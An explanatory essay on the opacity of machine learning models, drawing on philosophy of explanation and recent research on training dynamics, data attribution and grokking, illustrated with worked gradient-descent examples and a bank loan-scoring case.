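# Why machine learning models are hard to explain: automatic reweighting, complexity and the philosophy of explanation

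## What is it to explain a machine learning model, and what makes one opaque?

Machine learning uses computer algorithms to find patterns in data. An algorithm processes a large set of examples and produces a function, usually called a model, that makes predictions about new cases. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses. Many models predict well, but the people who built them often cannot explain why a model made a particular prediction. Philosophers and computer scientists call such models opaque. The term covers several kinds of ignorance, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of neural networks, the models most often called opaque.

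### How a neural network works

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. For each past borrower, it has a row of numbers (income, debts, years in the current job) and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The row is the input to a neural network, which consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function, which often acts as a threshold.

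Suppose one unit has a weight of 2 on income and −1.5 on debt, no bias, and an activation function that turns any negative sum into zero. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and debts of 0.4, on scales from 0 to 1, produces 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the unit passes on 0.4. Raise the debts to 0.9 and the sum falls to −0.35, so the unit passes on zero. The next layer treats these results as its own inputs, and so on up to the output, here a single score for the likelihood of repayment. A network with one layer between input and output computes

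y = **w** · max(0, W**x** + **b**) + c

where **x** is the applicant's row, W the table of weights leading into the middle layer, **b** that layer's biases, **w** the weights leading to the output and c a last bias. Deeper networks nest more steps of the same kind inside one another. Each operation is school arithmetic, but there are a great many of them: Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, put a typical model at millions of weights and the largest at trillions.

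People choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error, but not the weights. The weights start at more or less arbitrary values, and during training a learning algorithm changes them repeatedly to bring the predictions for past borrowers closer to the labels. According to Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, researchers usually then try the network on a test set, which is a batch of records held back from training. They alter the settings and train again if it does badly, and otherwise put it to use. In the simplest case the weights then stay fixed, and scoring a new applicant means running her numbers through the layers once.

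### Two things to explain

Philosophers of science divide an explanation into two parts. The explanandum (plural explananda) is what someone wants explained, and the explanans (plural explanantia) is the set of statements that explain it. If the kitchen floor is wet and a plumber finds a split hose behind the washing machine, the explanandum is "the kitchen floor is wet", and the explanans is the set of statements about the hose and the water in it. A good explanans for one explanandum may be useless for a related one, since the split hose explains why the floor is wet but not why the hose split.

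People can easily confuse explaining the bank's model with explaining why borrowers default. An applicant who asks why the model gave her a low score is asking about the model, and the answer would mention weights, training records, or the features to which the score responds. An economist who asks why people with records like hers tend to default is asking about borrowers. That answer would mention rents, illness and seasonal work, and it could be true even if no bank had ever trained a model. Buijsman and Durán report that Srećković and colleagues proposed terms for this distinction in 2022. A process explanation accounts for how a model came to a prediction, and a phenomenon explanation accounts for the thing in the world that the model predicts.

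Srećković and colleagues hold that machine learning makes it hard to explain both the process and the phenomenon. The process is too complex to survey, and the phenomenon goes unexplained because the method searches for correlations without any theory of what causes what. The first difficulty also makes the second worse, since scientists who cannot tell which correlations a model uses cannot design an experiment to check whether any of them is causal.

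Even a perfect process explanation may not provide a phenomenon explanation. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, discusses a 1978 model by Ray Fair in which a strong economy outweighs all other factors and gets the party in power re-elected. Anyone can follow how the model reaches its forecast, and the correlation is fairly robust, but later writers would not call it a satisfying theory until someone had explained the correlation. Creel calls the model opaque for that reason. It seems clearer to say that the model is easy to understand but does not explain the elections.

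Neuroscience is a partial exception. Buijsman and Durán point out that a unit in a neuroscience model can stand for an idealised nerve cell and a weight for the strength of a connection between cells, so an account of the network may also be a rough account of the brain. The match is loose, because real neurons are far more complicated and the usual training method is unrealistic for a brain. In other sciences, Buijsman and Durán find no explicit representation of physical quantities inside such models, and presumably no single weight in the bank's model stands for a borrower's rent either.

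Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes sorting questions about the model further, by which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which part does the explaining. He adds that when a why-question involves a contrast, it need not be between two inputs. The applicant may wonder why she scored lower than her neighbour, or why this year's model turned her down when last year's accepted the same inputs. The answer to the second question lies in a difference between the models, or between the data used to build them.

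### Opaque to whom, and when

Most of this literature starts from a definition of opacity that Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations. In 2004 he observed that people cannot inspect most of the steps by which a simulation gets from its initial state to its final one. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a process as epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if, at t, X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process. An element is epistemically relevant when it matters for knowing or justifying the result, and which elements matter depends on the kind of process. He also defined a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements.

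Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on who the agent is and when. The applicant who has only the bank's letter knows almost none of the relevant elements, while the engineer who has the weights knows many. Agents can even differ about which elements are relevant. One reader of a mathematical proof may take a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to count. An engineer who lacks the log of a run today may have it tomorrow. Humphreys considers a case where mathematicians find exact solutions to equations that at present only a computer can solve, step by numerical step. He argues that the passage from model to result would then no longer be opaque, although the equations would be the same as before. Essential opacity does not depend on the date, but it still depends on the agent, because a computation that no human could survey might be surveyable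 by a creature with a much larger memory.

The definition is also strict, because a single unknown element makes a process opaque. A great deal of ordinary technology is therefore opaque to nearly everyone, and the definition provides no way to rank one opaque process above another. Humphreys leaves readers to construct partial versions of the definition.

Humphreys attributed essential opacity to the speed and complexity of computations, but Creel thinks speed is irrelevant. A modern computer does even the simplest sum too fast for anyone to follow, but anyone can check it afterwards. A large program is hard to check because of its length, since going through it line by line might take longer than a lifetime. Even someone who finished might not understand how the steps combine to produce the result or how much each contributed.

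Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, reaches a compatible view by a different method. He collected remarks about opacity from working scientists and commentators on machine learning, then asked whether Humphreys's notion explains the problems they describe. It does so only in part. Humphreys's kind of opacity affects some machine learning, but researchers also have trouble because they lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. The difference affects what would solve the problem. Someone who knew every multiplication in the bank's network might still lack such a description, yet the network would not count as opaque to them on Humphreys's definition unless the description itself is one of the relevant elements.

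### What full access leaves behind

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. A company or a state may deliberately keep a system secret. The person affected may lack the technical skill to read code. Opacity may also come from how the algorithm works at the scale at which it is applied, because optimisation over a huge number of dimensions does not match the way people reason and assign meanings.

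These sources of opacity call for different remedies. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests education and independent experts for the lack of skill, and models that people can read, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, for the third source. It regards secrecy as hard to remove because firms and governments have an interest in it. COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, shows why the source of opacity has to be identified first. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), following Cynthia Rudin, notes that COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, while its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. A defendant assessed by COMPAS therefore needs disclosure, and a new technique for interpreting neural networks would not help.

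Suppose the bank publishes its data, code and weights, and pays a competent engineer to study them for the applicant. This removes the opacity caused by secrecy and lack of skill. Burrell's third source remains, because even with full access the engineer faces the same millions of numbers. Similarly, Stein and Raidl point out that the designers of a network may not understand how it learns, even though they have full access to the learning process.

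Creel takes up the matter at exactly this point, setting aside secrecy and lack of skill, and asks what a skilled person could still want to know. She distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, that is, the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey once ran the same calculation through two standard cosmology packages and, by comparing the results, uncovered coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed.
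- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. When cosmic rays flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, neither the algorithm nor the code will show it.

Any of these kinds of transparency can exist without the others, as a neural network shows. An engineer who has the weights and an input can trace the response of every unit, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense knows how the code works. But the engineer may still be unable to say why the network classifies successfully or what each unit contributed, so Creel concludes that the network lacks functional transparency. Creel adds in a note that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. People wrote the first and can know it thoroughly while the second remains obscure.

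An opaque model can still be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder studied how black hole images are made from sparse radio data, and they argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method when other methods provide independent checks on its results. People may likewise trust a scientific instrument because of its record, without knowing how it works. If these arguments are right, the case for explaining models cannot rest on accuracy alone. Creel adds that transparency makes faults easier to find when there is no other way to check a result, and that on some leading accounts a scientific explanation needs more than inputs and outputs. She also reports that doctors have declined to use diagnostic systems that came without reasons, even systems shown to reduce error.

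### Three gaps in one engineer's knowledge

Suppose the bank's model has refused a nurse with steady pay, and the engineer with full access tries to find out why. There are three separate things the engineer may not know.

She may not know what the model has learned. The records include postcodes, and the model might base low scores on those, on late payments, or on some combination of features that has no name. This ignorance of which features of the data a trained model relies on is called what-opacity. The term comes from Florian Boge, who, as Doboszewski and Elder report, treats what a network learns and how it learns as two dimensions of opacity. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys similarly wrote in 2021 of the "representational opacity" of deep networks, where part of what people cannot see is the content of the model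 that the system builds.

Suppose tests then show that the model relies mainly on debts and length of employment. The nurse's figures on both look unremarkable, yet her score is still 0.31. The engineer can print the output of every unit used to compute the score, but thousands of units each moved it slightly up or down, and the printout does not show which combinations mattered. This is inference opacity, the inability to say how a trained model gets from a given input to its output. Stein and Raidl use "prediction opacity" both for not knowing which real-world patterns a model encodes and for not knowing the reasons for its predictions. The nurse's case suggests separating the two, since an engineer could know which patterns the model encodes and still be unable to explain her score.

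The last gap concerns where the weights came from. The engineer can read every line of the learning algorithm and record every change it makes to the weights, but cannot say what in the loan records gave one connection in the middle of the network a weight of −0.82. Anders Søgaard calls this training opacity, and in *On the opacity of deep neural networks* he counts it, along with inference opacity, as a form of Creel's functional opacity. Stein and Raidl use a wider notion, learning opacity, which also covers the course of training as a whole, such as why it settled as quickly as it did. If the engineer trains the same network again on the same records from different starting weights, the connection may end up with another value, and the network may approve the nurse's loan.

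## How does training set the weights without anyone choosing them?

The connection with a weight of −0.82 reached that value through a long series of small changes, and nobody reviewed one change before the algorithm made the next. In this process, called automatic reweighting, the learning algorithm, not a person, sets the weights in response to the data. "Reweighting" has a different meaning in curriculum learning, where, as Stein and Raidl describe it, researchers decide how much each training example counts, for instance by making easy ones appear more often early in training. Automatic reweighting changes the multipliers inside the network, and all the examples may count the same.

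### One update, worked through

Most networks learn by some form of gradient descent, which repeats the same steps many times:

1. Feed a record into the network and calculate the output.
2. Compare the output with the label and turn the difference into a single number, the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse.
3. For each weight, calculate how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient.
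4. Change every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Take the next record and start again.

For a single weight w, the fourth step is

new w = old w − ε × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate for that weight, and ε is the learning rate, a small number that people set in advance. In practice the algorithm usually averages the gradient over a small batch of records before it changes anything.

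A network with one input, x, and two weights, w and v, is enough to show the arithmetic. Let its output be y = v · max(w·x, 0) and its loss be L = ½(y − t)², where t is the label, or target. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke derive this loss by assuming that the labels scatter around the predictions in a bell curve with a variance of 1. Under that assumption, lowering the loss makes the recorded labels more probable.

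Suppose the only record has x = 1 and t = 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and the weights start at w = 0.5 and v = 2. The output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is 1 too low, so the loss is 0.5. To find the gradient for w, the algorithm works backwards from the loss, a procedure called backpropagation. The loss changes with the output at a rate of y − t = −1, and the output changes with w at a rate of v·x = 2. Multiplying the two rates gives −2, so w moves from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The same calculation for v gives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, so v moves from 2 to 2.05. With both changes, the output is 1.435 and the loss falls to about 0.16. In a deep network, the algorithm multiplies more rates, one for each stage between the weight and the output.

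If v is 0.5 instead, with the same record and the same starting w, the output is only 0.25 and the error is larger than before, at −1.75. Yet the gradient for w is −1.75 × 0.5 = −0.875, and w moves only to 0.5875. With a smaller v, w has less effect on the output, so the algorithm changes w less. The table also gives the result of repeating the update on this one record until the output settles at 2.

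| | v starts at 2 | v starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| w at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output at the start | 1 | 0.25 |
| Gradient for w | −2 | −0.875 |
| w after one update | 0.7 | 0.5875 |
| Updates until the output is within 0.01 of the target | 7 | 16 |
| w at the end | about 0.94 | about 1.41 |
| v at the end | about 2.14 | about 1.41 |

In both cases, the weight w started at the same value and was trained on the same data, but it changed differently because another weight had a different value. Stein and Raidl note that in networks generally, the gradient depends on the current values of all the weights, so any weight may affect the next step of any other. These effects feed back on one another over a training run, which makes its course hard to predict.

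### A rule for each change, but no reason for the value

The engineer can fully explain why w ended at 0.94 in the first network by stating the rule, listing the updates and showing that each one follows from the last. But little of that explanation concerns the task. To fit the record, w times v only has to equal 2, and 0.94 × 2.14 does that no better than 1.41 × 1.41 or 4 × 0.5. The two finished networks compute the same function, since both double any positive input and turn any negative one into zero. Their weights differ because v started at a different value in each, and in a real network a random number generator would usually set that value.

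Some weights depend even less on the data. If w starts at −0.5, then w·x is negative, the output is zero, and the gradients for both weights are zero. Updates therefore change neither weight, so the network stays wrong by 2 and w ends at −0.5 only because it started there.

A loan officer writing a scoring rule by hand might take off 40 points for a payment missed in the past year and 15 for one missed three years ago. Asked about the 40, she can say that in the bank's files, recent missed payments have gone with default much more often than old ones, and that she wanted one recent missed payment to outweigh a good salary. She may be mistaken, or she may have copied the figure from an older form. But somebody chose it for a reason, and a colleague can argue that 40 is too harsh without revisiting the rest of the rule. The network's weight of −0.82 wasn't chosen by anyone for a reason, and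 a colleague who proposed −0.6 instead could defend it only by showing that the whole network predicted better with it.

A number that a machine calculates can still be easy to explain. Suppose a simple program sets one of its numbers to the share of past defaulters who had missed a payment, and the records show 312 out of 800, or 0.39. No person chose 0.39, but anyone can check it by counting, and it does not depend on the order in which the program read the records or on any other number in the model. A weight in a neural network cannot be traced to the records so directly, because its value also depends on the values that all the other weights had during training.

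### Three definitions of the gap

Boge, Søgaard, and Stein and Raidl each define the ignorance involved here, but their definitions concern different things. Boge's how-opacity concerns the way a deep network automatically changes the function it computes in response to data. Søgaard's training opacity means that an expert who inspects the network cannot say how the training data led to its parameters (the weights and biases). Stein and Raidl's wider notion, learning opacity, is a lack of understanding of how the weights change throughout training. They deliberately leave "understanding" undefined so that they can discuss several ways of lacking it.

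The two small networks show how these definitions differ. Boge would ask how the first network went from returning its positive inputs unchanged to doubling them. Søgaard would ask how the record produced a w of 0.94. Stein and Raidl would also ask why the second network needed 16 updates to get close to the target when the first needed 7. These questions can all be answered for networks with two weights. For the bank's network, a theory that predicted the speed of training might not explain the −0.82, and a complete account of how the data produced the −0.82 might not explain the speed.

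A finished network does not preserve its history, which is why Søgaard's phrase about inspection also matters. If both weights end at 1.41, they might both have started at 0.5 or both at 0.2. Boge and Grünke argue that this loss of history and the lack of human intervention make learning opaque in a way that ordinary computer simulations are not. A scientist who builds a simulation repeatedly tunes it, and so has some idea why it is set up as it is. A training algorithm may pass through the data tens of thousands of times with nobody intervening, and it seems impossible to work out its steps from the final weights. Boge and Grünke call this opacity induced by the method.

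They add that nobody can simply consult a record of the steps. That part of the argument is weaker, since a program can save every change it makes. But the log for the bank's network would hold millions of numbers for every update, and the reason for each change would be the same sort as in the small network, that the weight moved by a certain amount because the gradient had a certain value.

### Which examples produced a behaviour?

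An engineer who cannot explain a weight might ask the more modest question of which loan records are responsible for the nurse's low score. Training-data attribution tries to answer this. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames the question as a counterfactual, asking how the prediction would change if a particular example were altered or removed. The direct test is to delete the record, retrain the model and compare the predictions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats that comparison as the gold standard, but it takes a new training run for every record, which is infeasible for a large model.

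Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The influence of a training example z on a test case q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example, the same list of rates that the update uses, and ∇L(q) is the gradient for the test case. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the score is high, because a change of weights that improves the prediction on z tends to improve it on q too. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying an example's gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far the weights would shift if that example counted slightly more.

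Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually break the formula's assumptions. The formula requires the weights to be at a minimum of the loss, with the loss rising in every direction. Training often stops short of a minimum. The two-weight network fails the second condition, because w can fall while v rises and the loss stays at zero as long as their product is 2. H then has no inverse. Researchers have standard repairs, but Sindlinger and colleagues report that the repaired formula no longer estimates exactly what removing the example would do. The effect of removal is also hard to measure, because a second training run on the same data can come out differently by chance, and deleting one record may change little if many similar ones remain.

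Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the method works despite all this. They trained small language models with the 2019 GPT-2 architecture on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or supported a chosen fact. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the missing sentences had presumably made the difference. They then counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

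The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 51% for two other grammatical patterns and 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts, such as the capital of Poland, the best results were 35% on one body of text and 26% on Wikipedia. A keyword search, which compares words without using the model, found the reflexive sentences every time but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tasks.

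Many of the apparent misses were still loosely relevant. The sentence "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, for example Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also scored highly, which the team attributed to how it had scaled the scores.

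The retraining also raises the possibility that many facts have no small set of responsible sentences. Of the facts in the test, 3,221 had at least ten joint mentions in Wikipedia, and the full model had learned about a fifth of them, or some 660. The model trained on the filtered text failed on 261 of these 660, so it still got roughly 400 right. Some relevant sentences probably slipped through the filter, and a model can guess well from related material. Filtering even corrected some answers. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest, for instance, that removing "Warsaw" from the text left the model with one fewer wrong candidate for the capital of the Czech Republic, so it could choose "Prague". The models were small and each was trained only once, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

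In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on documents about made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same made-up value. Because the facts were invented, only those documents could have taught them to the model. The team varied how many documents stated each fact and measured what share of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

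When only one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of those documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 35% in both cases. TRAK found almost none when the data also included documents that copied the wording of the test question but described an irrelevant function. Keyword search again did well, because the invented names were easy to match. These results suggest that gradient-based methods would struggle with ordinary training data, where the same fact may appear in dozens of articles alongside similar statements about other things.

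Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. In the usual loss for language models, the gradient at each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, so the gradient nearly disappears at the words that state a well-learned fact. The two-weight network has the same problem. Once its output is 2, the error on its only record is zero, and so is the gradient. A score that multiplies gradients then assigns no influence to that record, even though the network learned only from it.

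The remedy was to calculate gradients with a different loss, −log[p/(1 − p)], which does not have that factor, and to count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together the two changes raised recall, the share of true documents found, by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, recall rose from 0.01 to 1.00 for a method that only compares gradients. On an outside benchmark, the new loss improved the results of retraining tests by up to 4.9 times. The remedy suits invented names particularly well because a few tokens carry all the evidence. It is less clear how much it would help with a behaviour that draws a little from all across the training data.

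Other researchers have tested attribution methods by changing the training data and retraining. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a test in which some training examples contained planted falsehoods, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". The researchers removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each entity, then retrained the model. The false answers came back less often when attribution methods had picked the examples than when simpler baselines had. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers filtered the data of large language models or changed how much examples counted. Newer methods try to avoid the formula. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, for example, describes adjusting the trained model in two directions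 and ranking the training examples by how much the loss on each one changes.

At present, attribution can often find the source of a behaviour that depends on a few distinctive documents, but it is much less reliable when the behaviour depends on many. Suppose it worked perfectly for the bank and returned the ten past borrowers whose records had lowered the nurse's score most. This would be useful to the engineer, particularly if some of those records contained errors, but she still would not know what in them had moved one connection to −0.82.

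### How much does the learning rule explain?

One reply is that the learning rule and the objective already explain a good deal about training, so people who call it opaque ask for too much. Boge and Grünke partly support this reply by distinguishing contingent opacity, which depends on the limits of a particular kind of agent, from fundamental opacity, which would affect any agent at any time. To tell which kind a process has, they imagine Laplace's demon, a being Laplace described in 1814 that could calculate the whole future from the present. Given the algorithm, the data and the starting weights, the demon could work through every step of training. The opacity is therefore contingent, and Boge and Grünke think people can overcome some of it.

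The training rule can explain some things about a model even to someone who can't trace every step of training. If a column in the bank's records is zero for every borrower, the gradient for each weight attached to that column is also zero, so plain gradient descent leaves those weights at their starting values. The engineer can explain those values without looking at the training run. The objective can also explain a model's faults. Suppose the label "defaulted" marks the loans that staff decided to call in early. Training then pushed the model towards predicting the staff's decisions, which explains why it gives lower scores to customers the staff used to distrust, whatever its weights are. This may be the most important thing for a regulator to know about the model.

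These explanations meet a standard that Boge and Grünke take from Feynman by way of the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. By that standard, someone has insight into an equation if they can tell what its solution will be like without solving it. The connection's value of −0.82 does not meet the standard because, as far as anyone knows, the only way to predict that value is to run the training, and even the demon would have to do so, though it would be faster.

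The reply also doesn't explain why separate training runs produce different networks. The two small networks had the same learning rule, objective and record, so none of these can explain why w ended at 0.94 in one and 1.41 in the other. That difference is harmless because the finished networks give identical answers, but in the bank's case a second training run could reverse the nurse's refusal. The rule and the objective would explain why both of the bank's networks predict repayment fairly well. To explain why only one of them refuses her, the engineer would have to look at what differed between the runs, such as the starting weights or the order of the records.

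## Why is the course of training hard to understand even with full access to it?

Suppose the engineer finds that the bank's two training runs differed only in their starting weights. She can replay either run exactly and look up any weight at any step, but she may still not understand why that difference led one network to refuse the nurse and the other to approve her. Stein and Raidl argue that training is a complex dynamical system, much like an ecosystem, and is hard to understand for some of the same reasons.

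### Training as a complex system

A dynamical system is a mathematical model of how something changes over time, with a set of possible states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one. Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system in which the state is the full list of the network's weights, the rule is the weight update, and the training data are the environment. Training also looks complex in the scientific sense, because many parts interact and an ordered result emerges without central control. Scientists disagree about how to define complexity, so Stein and Raidl use three properties found in most accounts: sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to context.

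A system is sensitive to initial conditions if small differences at the start can grow into large ones. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with the logistic map, which biologists use to model how the size of one generation affects the size of the next:

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

Here x is the size of the population on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is its growth rate. If r is 4 and two populations start at 0.51 and 0.52, they are even closer after one step, at 0.9996 and 0.9984. After five steps they are at 0.10 and 0.36, and after ten, at 0.530 and 0.996.

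In the natural sciences, this sensitivity makes models hard to test. Nobody can measure the starting state exactly, so a failed forecast may come from a bad model or from a tiny error in measurement. Stein and Raidl accept that this problem does not arise in machine learning, since researchers know both the rule and the starting weights. But they think researchers lack what Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding, the ability to control a system and anticipate its typical behaviour without an exact calculation. They say researchers often have to guess when choosing how to initialise a network.

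The two-weight network showed feedback in training, since the value of one weight affected how far the other moved. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey. A predator's chance of a kill depends on the number of prey, and each kill reduces that number. Equations for such systems often have no solution that anyone can write down. Nobody has a usable formula for the path of each weight in a realistic network either, so researchers run experiments and generalise from the results. That exposes them to the usual problems of statistical research. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 review by Herrmann and colleagues, who found that experimenters often favour the result they hope to show and define their concepts loosely, and that some findings have failed to replicate.

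Sensitivity to context means that training depends on the data and on their order. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. They first showed it squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then more varied shapes, and its final performance depended on when they switched. Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the change, and the retrained model gave different answers for 16 out of 30 test images. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how much small changes usually matter.

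Stein and Raidl suspect that this sensitivity also makes explanations of training less general, because an explanation that works for one dataset may fail for another. They found no studies that tested this.

### How small a change is enough?

Stein and Raidl's evidence on initialisation comes from Glorot and Bengio in 2010 and He and colleagues in 2015, who compared strategies for drawing the starting weights at random, so the parallel with the logistic map is inexact. With one activation function, the strategy changed the test error by up to 12%. In another experiment, a network learned with only one of the two strategies. One well-understood reason is that a poor strategy can leave many units on a flat part of their activation function, where the gradient is close to zero and the weights hardly move.

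The strategies differed only in the parameters of a probability distribution, which Stein and Raidl argue is a small change, but changing those parameters alters every weight at once. The two populations in the logistic map followed the same rule from slightly different starting points. Stein and Raidl also say that the strategy matters more than the exact weights. A test of sensitivity closer to the logistic map would keep the strategy and change one weight.

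In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then trained it again, keeping everything else the same but changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, and after three passes by more than 10. By the end, both were right about 90% of the time.

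Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 networks for each possible source of variation and counted how often two networks disagreed about a test image.

| What differed between the runs | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|
| All the starting weights | 10.7% |
| The order of the data | 10.6% |
| Tiny variations in the graphics software's arithmetic | 10.5% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% |

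The smallest possible change had about as much effect as redrawing all the starting weights. The effect was weaker on an easier task, recognising handwritten digits, where models disagreed on 0.30% of images after one-bit changes and on 0.54% after new starting weights. Linear models, which have no middle layer, kept the same predictions on every test image, but adding a single middle layer was enough to make training unstable.

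*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) later measured when this sensitivity occurs. The researchers trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, altered the copy slightly and trained both to the end on the same data in the same order. They then gradually blended one network's weights into the other's and measured the loss along the way. If the loss rises, the two networks have settled in different low-loss regions, and the height of the rise is called a barrier.

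Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same changes had much less effect after just 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only very large changes had any effect. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the instability.

Summers and Dinneen had found the timing less important. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let them vary, and the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as before. The two findings are probably compatible, because Summers and Dinneen let random variation continue until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one small change and removed all other differences.

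Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the gap between two networks grew exponentially, as in textbook chaos, and found that it did not. This does not refute Stein and Raidl, who deliberately left exponential growth out of their definition. Training is sensitive to tiny changes but does not follow the pattern of the logistic map.

### Do different weights mean different behaviour?

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, as the two-weight networks did. In larger networks, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as they could, but the barriers remained. They could not rule out a better matching, but the networks also responded differently to the same images in their last layers, which suggests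 that they had learned different functions.

The differences seem to affect individual cases much more than overall quality. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on the same photographs, changing only the random choices. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and a few passed 95%. To see whether the higher-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02%, so nearly all their advantage on the first half was luck.

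Each image had its own chance of being misclassified, and a network's errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of networks should have got both right, and 21.83% did.

Jordan notes that quality did vary between runs when training was very unstable or too short, or when the test data came from a different source than the training data. The last exception might apply to a bank whose new applicants differ from its past borrowers. Otherwise, if the bank's network behaves like Jordan's, retraining it would hardly change how many applicants it misjudges but could change whether the nurse is one of them.

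### Two surprises

Researchers can also fail to understand training as a whole. A well-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. On tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2, a network first learns its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. Then, after a long period in which the training loss hardly changes, it suddenly starts to get the new ones right. Someone who stopped training as soon as the network fitted the data would conclude that it had only memorised the answers.

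Researchers know a good deal about the finished networks, some of which use a recognisable mathematical method. But the reason for the delay was still an open question in March 2026, according to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026). Several explanations compete. One is that training slowly pushes the network from memorised answers towards a simpler general rule. Another, which *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes to Kumar and colleagues, is that the network hardly changes its internal features at first and only later begins to learn useful ones.

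Many versions of the first account rely on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. But *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes an experiment in which grokking occurred without weight decay, so shrinking weights cannot be essential. The review also concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

Researchers can nevertheless control grokking to some extent. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites an experiment in which amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient made grokking happen more than 50 times sooner. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simplified setting in which four quantities determine whether and when grokking occurs: the initialisation, the strength of the signal, the penalty on the weights, and the number of examples relative to the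 size of each input. Grokking may also be less sudden than it appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a measure with a cut-off, such as marking answers right or wrong, can make gradual progress look like a jump.

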